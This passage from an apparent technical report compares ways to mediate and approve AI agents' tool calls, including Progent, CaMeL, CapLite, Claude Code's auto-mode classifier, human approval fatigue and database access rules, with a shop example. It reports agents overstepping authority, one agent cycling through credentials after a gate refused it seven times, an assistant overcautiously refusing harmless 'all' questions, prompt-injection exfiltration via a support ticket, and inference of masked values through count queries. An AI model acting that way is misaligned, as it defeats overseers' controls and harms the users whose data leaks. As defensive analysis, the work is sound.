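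Without an output schema, a mediator can still refuse calls, narrow arguments and search the response for patterns, but it can't reliably remove a field. Millstone and colleagues describe two remedies. The server's developer can add a schema, or whoever runs the mediator can supply one in an extra layer of software and keep it matched to what the server returns. The shop wrote its own server, so adding a schema is a small job. An extra layer for somebody else's server needs constant attention, because the next release may insert a column and move the email address to where the status used to be.

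### Rules over tool names and arguments

Some designs avoid most of the connector work by examining only the tool's name and arguments, which are already in every call. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to test and an action to take. A rule for the shop might require a person to confirm when the agent calls `issue_refund` for more than 100 euros. The action can also be to have the agent examine itself, which again relies on the model's own judgement. Someone has to foresee each dangerous case and write a rule for it.

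Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, also checks each MCP call against written rules and allows it, denies it or requires approval. It inspects responses as well. Microsoft found that checking a call against typical rules takes less than a millisecond. But the toolkit doesn't yet evaluate a series of individually allowed calls together, so 212 small refunds could get through.

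Fixed rules have to suit every task the agent may receive, so they tend to be loose. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead has a language model write a new policy for each request. For "Where is order A-1042?", the whole policy might be one rule that allows `query_orders` when `order_id` is "A-1042". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

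The agent may discover later that it needs more. If a staff member says, "Do what Jo's email asks," the agent can't know which tools that involves until it has read the email. The language model therefore proposes policy updates as results come in, and a planted instruction could influence those proposals. Progent compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P, and the update takes effect at once only if

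**allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P)**

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Any other update needs approval. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether some call could satisfy the new rules but not the old ones, makes the comparison. A model that falls for a planted instruction can then propose a wider policy but can't put it into force.

How much this helps depends on the approver. Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools encounter planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. The researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, and the share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. With the initial policy frozen, it was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion,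 no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was fairly little to review.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver protects against this loosening only if someone examines the expansions.

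An organisation can also place a fixed, generic policy above the ones that the model writes for each task. In the procedure that Shi, He and colleagues describe, no task policy can then allow a call that the generic policy forbids. If no generic rule matches a call, however, the task policy decides and may allow it. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee, as they state, that the combination allows only what the generic policy allows. A shop that wanted a ceiling like OBPE's would have to explicitly forbid everything above it.

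Rules over arguments also do little to restrict content. If a policy lets the agent email r.lind@example.com with any text, it also lets the agent send that person another customer's address. Shi, He and colleagues exclude attacks that need no permission beyond the task's own, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product, and attacks that only affect what the agent writes to its user. When Progent is installed as a proxy, it also misses any tool built into the agent itself, so it does not achieve complete mediation.

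### The origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, decides whether to allow a tool call based partly on where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A privileged language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result as a variable. Every variable carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags.

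Suppose a staff member asks the shop's agent to email the customer on A-1042 about a delay. The program looks up the order, takes the address from it and sends the message. A delivery note containing "refund in full" can't add a refund, because the model that wrote the program never receives the note. If the note contains a different email address and the quarantined model returns that one by mistake, the address is still tagged as coming from the note, so a policy can block any email to it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits or blocks email as a whole. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

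CaMeL replaces the agent's usual loop, so a developer can't simply place it in front of an existing agent. The model also has to write a program that runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even in restricted Python, features such as dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. A value can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong for the task. In the chipped-mug case, a staff member asked for the refunds and the order numbers came from the shop's database, so the tags alone would give no reason to block the refunds.

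### Committing to writes before reading

A language model writes both the policy in Progent and the program in CaMeL. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) argue in *CapLite* that a small model can't be trusted to write either one. In November 2026, they presented an alternative in which no model output grants any authority.

CapLite first shows the model only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the model plans at most ten tool calls. The agent can then make up to ten lookups, but it cannot add, remove or reorder writes, whatever the lookups return. If the plan left an argument open, code extracts possible values from the lookup results and the model picks one. Before each write, the mediator checks every argument that determines whom or what the write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or an order number. Each must match a value the user stated in the request or has since confirmed.

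The plan for "Where is order A-1042?" should contain no writes, so a refund request in a note can't trigger a refund. "Refund 12 euros on A-1042" works because both values are in the request. For "Refund everyone who received a chipped mug from last week's bad batch", the order numbers appear only in the database, so CapLite would ask for confirmation. That would have held up the 182 wrong refunds along with the 30 right ones.

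CapLite also needs no hand-written policy. It classifies a tool as a read or a write by the first verbs in its name and description, and it denies tools it can't classify. Its list of write verbs contains neither "issue" nor "deploy", so two of the shop's three tools would work only if their descriptions began with a verb such as "send" or "publish".

Xu and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. They measured cost in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes:

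| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The zero is not very surprising, because CapLite's design rules out most of these attacks in advance. The count also excludes an attack that only tries to plant a sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent. Xu and colleagues' tests with parts of the design removed, run on eight of the models, are more informative. Without the check on arguments, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the check was kept but writes could be added after reading, 53 succeeded, because an attacker can sometimes reach the goal using only values the user mentioned.

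In exchange, agents using CapLite finish fewer tasks, and the drop can be much larger with a more capable model. With Qwen3.5-9B, the completion rate under attack fell from 84.4% without a defence to 33.2% with CapLite. CapLite's plans can't loop over a list of orders or branch on what a lookup returns. In 43% of the failures that occurred without an attack, the plan lacked a write that the task needed. Better planners would probably avoid some of those failures, but nobody has tested CapLite on the strongest current models.

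CaMeL's low score is also partly due to the models, which write the programs it runs. With eight of the 15 models, these programs failed to run in more than 15% of tasks. With Gemma-4-12B, which wrote them reliably, CaMeL completed 55.5% of attacked tasks, compared with 42.0% for CapLite.

Progent did worse here than in its own tests, in which GPT-4o wrote the policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2%, because larger models followed planted instructions more readily and their policies didn't make up for it. The rate with GPT-4o was 1.0%, which suggests that it doesn't simply keep rising as models grow.

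CapLite doesn't constrain the text of a message, most dates, or the final answer, so planted text could still change the content of a permitted email to a customer. CapLite also lets the agent read whatever its tools return, including the email address that OBPE removed. But OBPE would let a planted note trigger any refund that its policies allow. A shop could reasonably combine them, using OBPE's editing for lookups and CapLite's rule for refunds.

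### A mistaken policy, faithfully enforced

None of these designs can detect a valid policy that differs from what its author meant. If the shop's data manager writes a refund limit of 400 euros instead of 40, the mediator will let through every mistaken refund of 390 euros, and the log will show no errors.

Millstone and colleagues concede this. Software can analyse the Cedar part of a policy and find rules that conflict, rules that never take effect, or a policy that denies everything, but it can't tell that a value of 400 should have been 40. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, acknowledge the same limit in a related design, where an operational policy may add to a root policy but never weaken it. They state that conforming to their specification doesn't establish that the recorded intent is what a person wanted, or that every call goes through the check.

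The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit in a prompt, where it is just as easy to mistype and the model might not follow it. A colleague can read a written policy before it takes effect. A mistake in the policy produces the same result each time, so it is easier to find in a log, and one edit corrects it for every agent. The owner's ceiling also limits the effect of some mistakes. If the developer of the operations agent writes a policy that is far too loose, the agent still gets no more than the data manager allowed, so the shop should review the owner policy most carefully.

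This defence is weaker for Progent, because a policy that a model writes for one request may take effect without anyone reading it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, such policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. A person can review these policies, as in Progent's manual mode, but then has to review one for every request.

### What a refusal gives away

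A refusal also gives the agent information. If the mediator answers, "You can't read this order because it is under fraud review," the agent learns the fact that the rule protects and may repeat it. Chinaei (2026) notes in *Causality Laundering* that a system that tracks only data from successful calls will miss this leak, because a refused call returns no data to track.

The usual reply is to make refusals uninformative. OBPE returns the same kind of plain failure for every denied call and a pending status for every held call, without naming the policy or the reason. That makes it harder for the agent to correct an honest mistake. Progent instead returns the reason for blocking a call by default, along with a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, which helps the agent finish its task. The shop could explain refusals that depend only on the form of a call, such as a limit that is too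 high, and give no reason for those that depend on what the database contains.

Sometimes the mediator can avoid refusing a call. In the lookup for r.lind@example.com, it dropped the order under review from the results, so the response looked as it would have if the order didn't exist. Small differences in timing may remain, and Millstone and colleagues' guarantees don't cover timing or attempts to work out the policy by probing.

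Chinaei proposes recording each refusal and treating the agent's next call as possibly influenced by it. The mediator can't detect whether the refusal affected the model, so this approach will also flag some harmless calls. For a small shop, it's probably enough to keep refusals uninformative and send an alert when an agent gets several in a row.

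## Approval by people and by automatic reviewers

Some calls are too risky to allow by rule but too useful to refuse. For example, the shop needs new versions of its website, but no fixed rule can determine whether today's version is ready for customers. The mediator can hold such a call for approval, which is a decision on that one call by a person or an automatic reviewer.

### What an approval covers

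Suppose the agent asks at 14:00 to publish version 2.4 on the live site. The mediator holds the call and stores a record like this:

```json
{
  "held_call": "h-318",
  "agent": "ops-agent",
  "tool": "deploy_release",
  "arguments": { "version": "2.4", "target": "live" },
  "build_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "replaces": "2.3",
  "policy_version": 41,
  "expires": "14:30"
}
```

Millstone and colleagues list the requirements for a mediator to release a held call. The policy must authorize the approver, and the mediator must verify the approver's identity. The request must wait on a channel that the agent can't read or forge. The decision must cover one complete record that nobody can alter, and it must release that call only once. If no decision arrives by the deadline, the mediator must refuse the call, so that a deployment requested at three in the morning doesn't go live because nobody was awake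 to review it. An approval can't override the owner policy. Millstone and colleagues didn't test human approval in their evaluation.

To detect changes, the mediator can compute a digest of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record does. It releases the call only if

**digest(call about to run) = digest(call approved)**

The lead developer approves the record at 14:05. At 14:10 the agent corrects a spelling mistake and asks to publish version 2.5 instead. The digests differ, so the approval is void and the new call needs its own. Needing a second approval for one spelling mistake is irritating, but the mediator cannot check that nothing else changed.

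The record must also contain everything that affects the outcome. If the agent rebuilt the site and called the result 2.4 again, the arguments would be identical, and only the build's fingerprint would reveal the change. If a colleague published an urgent fix, version 2.3.1, at 14:08, deploying version 2.4 would remove it, so the mediator should also compare the live version with the one in the record before it acts.

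*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test for the same failure in a system that develops trading strategies with language models. The test replaces a strategy after its approval and checks whether the system accepts the replacement under the old decision. The failure also occurs in general agent software. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten agent runtimes in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). They could assess this point in eight of them, and in four of those eight the call could change after approval.

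In *Agenra* (2026), each permit covers one operation with its exact arguments, and an attempt uses up the permit even if the tool fails. This is safer than allowing the permit to be reused, because an error from `issue_refund`, such as a dropped connection, doesn't prove that no money moved. However, the agent can still submit the same refund as a new request and receive a second permit. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay and proposes identifying each action by its effect and counting every repetition against the number that the user authorized.

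An approver also needs an accurate description of the call. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the person approves the agent's description, which may be wrong. Kodathala and colleagues therefore argue that trusted code should generate the prompt from the stored call. They tested 15 language models as approvers, but no people. The models caught 30% of attacks when they received the agent's description and 98% when they received the actual call. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

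### Permission modes as standing approvals

Asking about every call is slow, so many products let users approve a class of calls in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six settings, which differ in what goes ahead without a prompt:

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt |
|---|---|
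| Manual | reading files in the project and other read-only commands |
| Accept edits | the same, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project |
| Plan | research; edits normally wait until the user approves a written plan |
| Auto | routine actions, and others that a second model, the classifier, allows |
| Don't ask | read-only actions and whatever the user approved in advance; the rest fails |
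| Bypass permissions | almost everything |

Users can add their own rules to allow, ask about or deny particular commands, and a deny rule works in every mode.

Each mode acts as a standing approval. It covers calls that nobody has seen yet, so there is no approved record to compare them with, and its safety depends on how broad a class of calls it allows. For instance, a rule that allows any `python` command approves every Python program the agent might write. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter, which it considers about the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

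A standing approval can be much narrower than that. Kodathala and colleagues describe a grant that fixes every argument except those the user explicitly leaves open within a limit. The grant expires after a set number of uses or at a set time. For the chipped mugs, a staff member could have approved refunds of up to 12 euros on last week's mug orders, at most 35 times, until six o'clock.

### Approval fatigue

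Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Anthropic gives it as a reason for Claude Code's auto mode. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve calls carelessly. If 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all calls, so a reviewer who approves 97% could be too cautious. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. But people also reject plans because they'd prefer a different design, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

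Research from outside Anthropic provides better evidence of approval fatigue. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing the information in prompts because of time pressure, tiredness or the amount of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

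*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Improvements in the agents don't fully explain the rise, because it remained after the researchers controlled for the date. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. However, reviewing finished code is a different task from answering an approval prompt, and reviewers who turn down nearly two thirds of submissions are unlikely to be approving by reflex.

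### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The current version starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting overrides this.

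Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows most reads and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for any `python` command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

As Anthropic described the original design, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, the same model considers the call again with written reasoning. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized:

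| | Safe calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets some dangerous calls back through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

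The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a bad call, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if anything looks like an attack.

This protection hides some useful facts from the classifier. If a staff member says "refund the customer whose parcel got lost" and the agent calls `issue_refund` for A-1042, the classifier can't check whether A-1042 is the right order without the database result. For a few commands, Claude Code looks up the missing fact and gives it to the classifier. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, it checks whether there are any.

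The classifier blocks production deployments by default. A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. The developer of an MCP tool can also mark it as requiring user interaction, which prevents the classifier from approving it on the user's behalf. The shop might reasonably offer large refunds as a separate tool and mark it this way.

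### After repeated refusals

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and usually tries another way. A false alarm may therefore lead to only one retry and need no human attention, but an agent can also keep looking for a way around a correct refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a mock environment in which a gate rejected one agent's destructive request seven times as the agent tried one credential after another.

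Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and asks the user instead. Users can't change these limits. If an unattended run reaches one of them, the current version continues without the blocked action, whereas Anthropic's original design ended the run. After twenty blocks overnight, the shop would have a list to read in the morning, but it would probably prefer an alert.

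### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for preferring the classifier is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

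The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed roughly constant.

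A planted command measures how many dangerous calls the reviewer catches, which an approval rate can't show. The earlier cost rule for the shop assumed that a person catches 90% of wrong refunds, which made checking a 400-euro refund worth 7.20 euros. If the person catches only 13.6%, the check saves about 1.09 euros and costs 1 euro.

However, the code wasn't the testers' own, and a sensible person might approve a destructive command in an environment that exists only for a study. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably do better, though nobody has measured how much. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Fatigue still accounts for only part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had seen a long run of prompts.

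Anthropic also tested its own product, and it published no false-block rate for this experiment, in which a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The only false-block rate it gives is the 0.4% from the earlier test, which involved its own staff and an older version of the classifier.

It also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

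### An example with 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. Applying the published rates gives:

| Reviewer | Dangerous calls missed | Safe calls held up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Person, average in the tester study | 8.6 | 9,990 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 | 9,990 |
| Classifier, first stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, miss rate from the tester study | 1.1 | 40 |
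| Classifier, miss rate from the 52 real cases | 1.7 | 40 |

When a person reviews the calls, every safe call counts as held up because work stops until someone answers. The table combines rates from different tests, so the decimal places aren't reliable. But even if the classifier blocked ten times as many safe calls, it would hold up 400 of them, still far fewer than a human reviewer would.

A more careful person could miss fewer dangerous calls than the automatic reviewer. Someone who caught 95% of them would miss an average of only 0.5 out of 10, but would have to answer 10,000 prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a regression for anyone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

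The shop could use both by having a person review the calls that the classifier blocks. That person would get about 49 requests, nearly one in five of them dangerous, instead of 10,000 requests with one in a thousand dangerous. This should make it easier to stay alert, though the tester study didn't cover this arrangement. The person still wouldn't see the one or two dangerous calls that the classifier allows.

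### Tests by outsiders

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had studied and a separate set it had never received. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off. OpenAI's Codex, a competing coding agent, has a similar automatic reviewer, and its results are more informative. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol let through 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

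*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that independent researchers found more failures using the benchmark AmPermBench. Automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a harder case, where the command looks harmless but the code it runs does damage. Each of their 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update with `make migrate`. The classifier allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

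These researchers were promoting a rival design, Caper, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Their result therefore tests Anthropic's rules and the information it gives the classifier, but doesn't measure the miss rate of the model Anthropic uses. Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

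The tester study and this one don't conflict, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous as written. In the shop, a reviewer who sees the arguments to `issue_refund` can likewise refuse an amount of 5,000 euros. But neither a rested developer nor a better classifier could tell from a prompt to approve `deploy_release` with version "2.4" that the new version sells a 400-euro coffee machine for 4 euros.

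For deployments, the mediator should first publish the version on the test server and add the results to the approval request, including any changed prices. Caper's method doesn't work for refunds, since restoring a saved copy of the shop's system won't bring the money back.

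## Database reads

Few shops would have a person approve every order lookup, so the protection for reads has to come mainly from the interface that the agent gets. Suppose the shop's orders table contains nine recent orders:

| Order | Email | Town | Item | Status | Past dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1042 | r.lind@example.com | Ashby | mug | shipped | no |
| A-1043 | m.okoro@example.com | Ashby | coffee machine | shipped | yes |
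| A-1044 | j.hale@example.com | Ashby | mug | delivered | no |
| A-1045 | s.petit@example.com | Ashby | grinder | delivered | no |
| A-1046 | d.ruiz@example.com | Milton | mug | in review | yes |
| A-1047 | k.novak@example.com | Milton | coffee machine | shipped | no |
| A-1048 | l.frost@example.com | Milton | mug | delivered | yes |
| A-1049 | p.sand@example.com | Milton | grinder | paid | no |
| A-1050 | b.amsel@example.com | Milton | mug | shipped | no |

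The last column records whether the customer has ever disputed a card payment. The shop wants its operations agent to answer staff questions about deliveries without revealing email addresses, past disputes or the order under fraud review.

### Four interfaces to the same table

| Interface | What the agent can learn | Useful work lost | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL | all nine orders, all six columns | none | nobody, beyond the login's own permissions |
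| SQL on a read-only account | the same | corrections to the data | the database |
| SQL under row and column rules | eight orders, four columns | questions that need the hidden data | the database, or the application in front of it |
| Fixed query tools | whatever each tool returns | questions that nobody foresaw | the tool's developer |

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. With free-form SQL, the agent has one tool, which takes any query the model writes. If asked which Ashby orders are still on their way, the model might write `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE town = 'Ashby'`. The asterisk requests every column, so four customers' email addresses and dispute histories enter the model's context along with the answer.

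On a read-only account, the same query returns the same rows, so the account protects the table from changes but keeps nothing secret.

Row-level rules determine which records a login can read, and column-level rules determine which fields. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, town, item, status) ON orders TO agent;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
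CREATE POLICY hide_reviews ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO agent USING (status <> 'in review');
```

The model's query now fails because the asterisk includes columns that the agent's login can't read. If the model names only permitted columns, the query succeeds. The order in review disappears from every result, so a count of Milton orders returns four instead of five. The agent can no longer find out whether people with past disputes tend to buy coffee machines, which is a reasonable question for the shop's manager to ask.

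Rules that depend on which staff member is asking are harder to write, because the agent usually sends every request through one login. Developers often store the person's name in a session setting, which the rule then reads. In PostgreSQL, a query can change such a setting, so a model that writes its own SQL could switch to another person's permissions. A separate login for each role avoids this.

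A fixed query tool runs a query written by a developer, and the model supplies only typed arguments. For example, `orders_in_transit` might take a town and return order numbers and items. It answers the Ashby question and can't return an email address, but "Which item sells best in Milton?" needs another tool. If the developer's code pastes the town's name straight into the SQL, a model could bypass these limits by supplying a "town" that contains a second query. An agent could also read a whole table through a tool that returns one order at a time by trying every order number, unless the mediator limits the number of calls.

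### Peer reviews behind read-only SQL

*Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes how the software consultancy Evil Martians ran into the limits of read-only access with Ocean, an assistant for its own staff. Ocean wrote its own SQL, and the application accepted only queries that read data. Most of that data was already visible to the whole company, but the company then added peer reviews to the same application, and its chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

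The developers loaded demonstration data and asked Ocean for all active review assignments, including feedback and scores. Ocean returned both, along with the reviewers' names, which they hadn't asked for. The test involved no planted instructions or other tricks. The application's Ruby code enforced rules about who could read which reviews, but Ocean bypassed them by sending SQL directly to the database.

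The developers rejected several remedies. Removing SQL would have taken away most of Ocean's value, since staff used it for questions nobody had planned for, such as which projects two people had worked on at the same time. Database-level rules would have duplicated the Ruby ones, and their database, SQLite, has neither user roles nor row-level security. Inserting the rules into each query automatically would have made privacy depend on a home-made query rewriter. They also built a prototype that generated lookup tools from the rules. It worked, but the list of tools grew with every rule, and the machinery was harder to audit than the rules it protected, so they deleted most of it.

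The design they kept requires each table to have a declaration of the rows and columns that Ocean may return. For peer reviews, the rows are the current user's own assignments as a reviewer, and the columns leave out feedback and scores. Ocean can't access a table that has no declaration. It may write SQL for tables that are fully open to staff. A parser identifies every table in the query, and the tool refuses the query if any of them has restrictions. For a restricted table, Ocean must use a second tool, which accepts exact-match filters, a list of columns, a simple sort order and a row limit. This tool applies the declaration to the result.

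Platonov and Turner show a run in which a user asks which projects they share with the people they are due to review. Ocean fetches the assignments through the restricted tool, then uses the returned identifiers to query the open project tables with SQL. The run took at least six calls, where free-form SQL might have needed one. When the developers repeated the original test, no feedback or scores reached the model.

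Ocean also began to refuse harmless questions that contained words such as "all" or "everyone", apparently because it treated them as attempts to get around the rules. The developers explained in the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user may see, and Ocean began answering such questions again. The prompt is a good place for this explanation because the access rules still apply if the model misreads it.

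If a declaration omits the list of columns, Ocean gets every column of the permitted rows, which is a risky default. The developers keep a register of sensitive fields and run a test that fails if an explicit list includes one, but such a test could miss sensitive fields exposed because somebody forgot to write the list.

The shop could copy the two-path design by allowing SQL queries on its product and stock tables and limiting access to orders to a restricted tool. A manager could then ask anything about stock, but could ask about customers only within the limits the data manager had declared.

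### The Supabase demonstration

Row-level rules give no protection if the agent logs in with an account that bypasses them. The security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with the MCP server of Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attacker who files a support ticket containing instructions. When a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest tickets, the assistant reads the instructions and can follow them. Because its account bypasses row-level rules, it can read a private table of access tokens and write the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The Supabase server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

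Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), accepts that an agent connected to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but attributes the problem to how language models use tools rather than to MCP. It says no customer had reported such a leak. It also disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, while conceding that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. These positions are compatible because the database enforced its rules, which exempted the server's account.

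Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in the results. This reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Read-only mode does more against this attack because, as Willison points out, the assistant can no longer write the stolen data into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, which seems right, since the assistant could still reveal the tokens in its answer.

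Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, but to use a development database or an anonymized copy. Supabase adds in its documentation that anyone who must use real data should turn on read-only mode and limit the server to one project. The setup page fills in both settings as parameters in the server's web address. Without the project parameter, according to Supabase, the server can reach every project in the organization.

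This advice suits a programmer building an application, but the shop's operations agent can't report on real deliveries from an anonymized copy. It needs to read the real data through an account subject to the row and column rules.

### Learning a hidden value from counts

An agent can sometimes work out a hidden value from answers it is allowed to receive. In one test of OBPE, Millstone and colleagues masked an email field in every response, but the agent could still filter by that field. It searched for fragments of addresses and reported how many rows matched: two for "@partner", and one each for "yara" and "singh". The backend compared the fragments with the real addresses, and the mediator masked only the returned rows. The automatic check for exposed values recorded no failure. Two language models serving as judges disagreed about whether the agent had disclosed a protected fact or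 only that such data existed.

An agent could recover a whole masked email address by filtering on it repeatedly. Suppose a shop masks emails in responses but lets the agent filter by them. To find out who placed order A-1043, the agent can ask how many orders have that number and an email whose first character comes before "n". The count, 0 or 1, rules out about half the possible characters. If an address can contain 40 different characters, six such counts are enough to identify each character, because 2⁶ = 64. The seven characters of "m.okoro" take at most 42 counts, which an agent can make in a few minutes.

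The column-level rule in PostgreSQL prevents this, since a login without permission to read a column can't filter by it either. A mediator in front of the database needs its own rule. Millstone and colleagues warn that banning every filter on a hidden field would go too far, because many legitimate row-level rules use such filters. For example, the rule that withheld an order from the earlier lookup used a hidden fraud flag. The mediator therefore has to distinguish the filters the policy adds from those the model chooses.

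In four of OBPE's 1,065 trials with all of its available protections on, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered its context. The agent had assembled it from a visible name and the organization's usual address pattern, in some cases while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address. No limit on queries can prevent this. If every address has the form firstname.lastname@company, anyone who sees a name can work out the address, so the organization has to hide both or accept that neither is secret. The check looked for exact matches, so the four cases include only correct guesses. An agent that guesses wrongly and then sends an email may deliver one person's details to another.

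### The tracker problem

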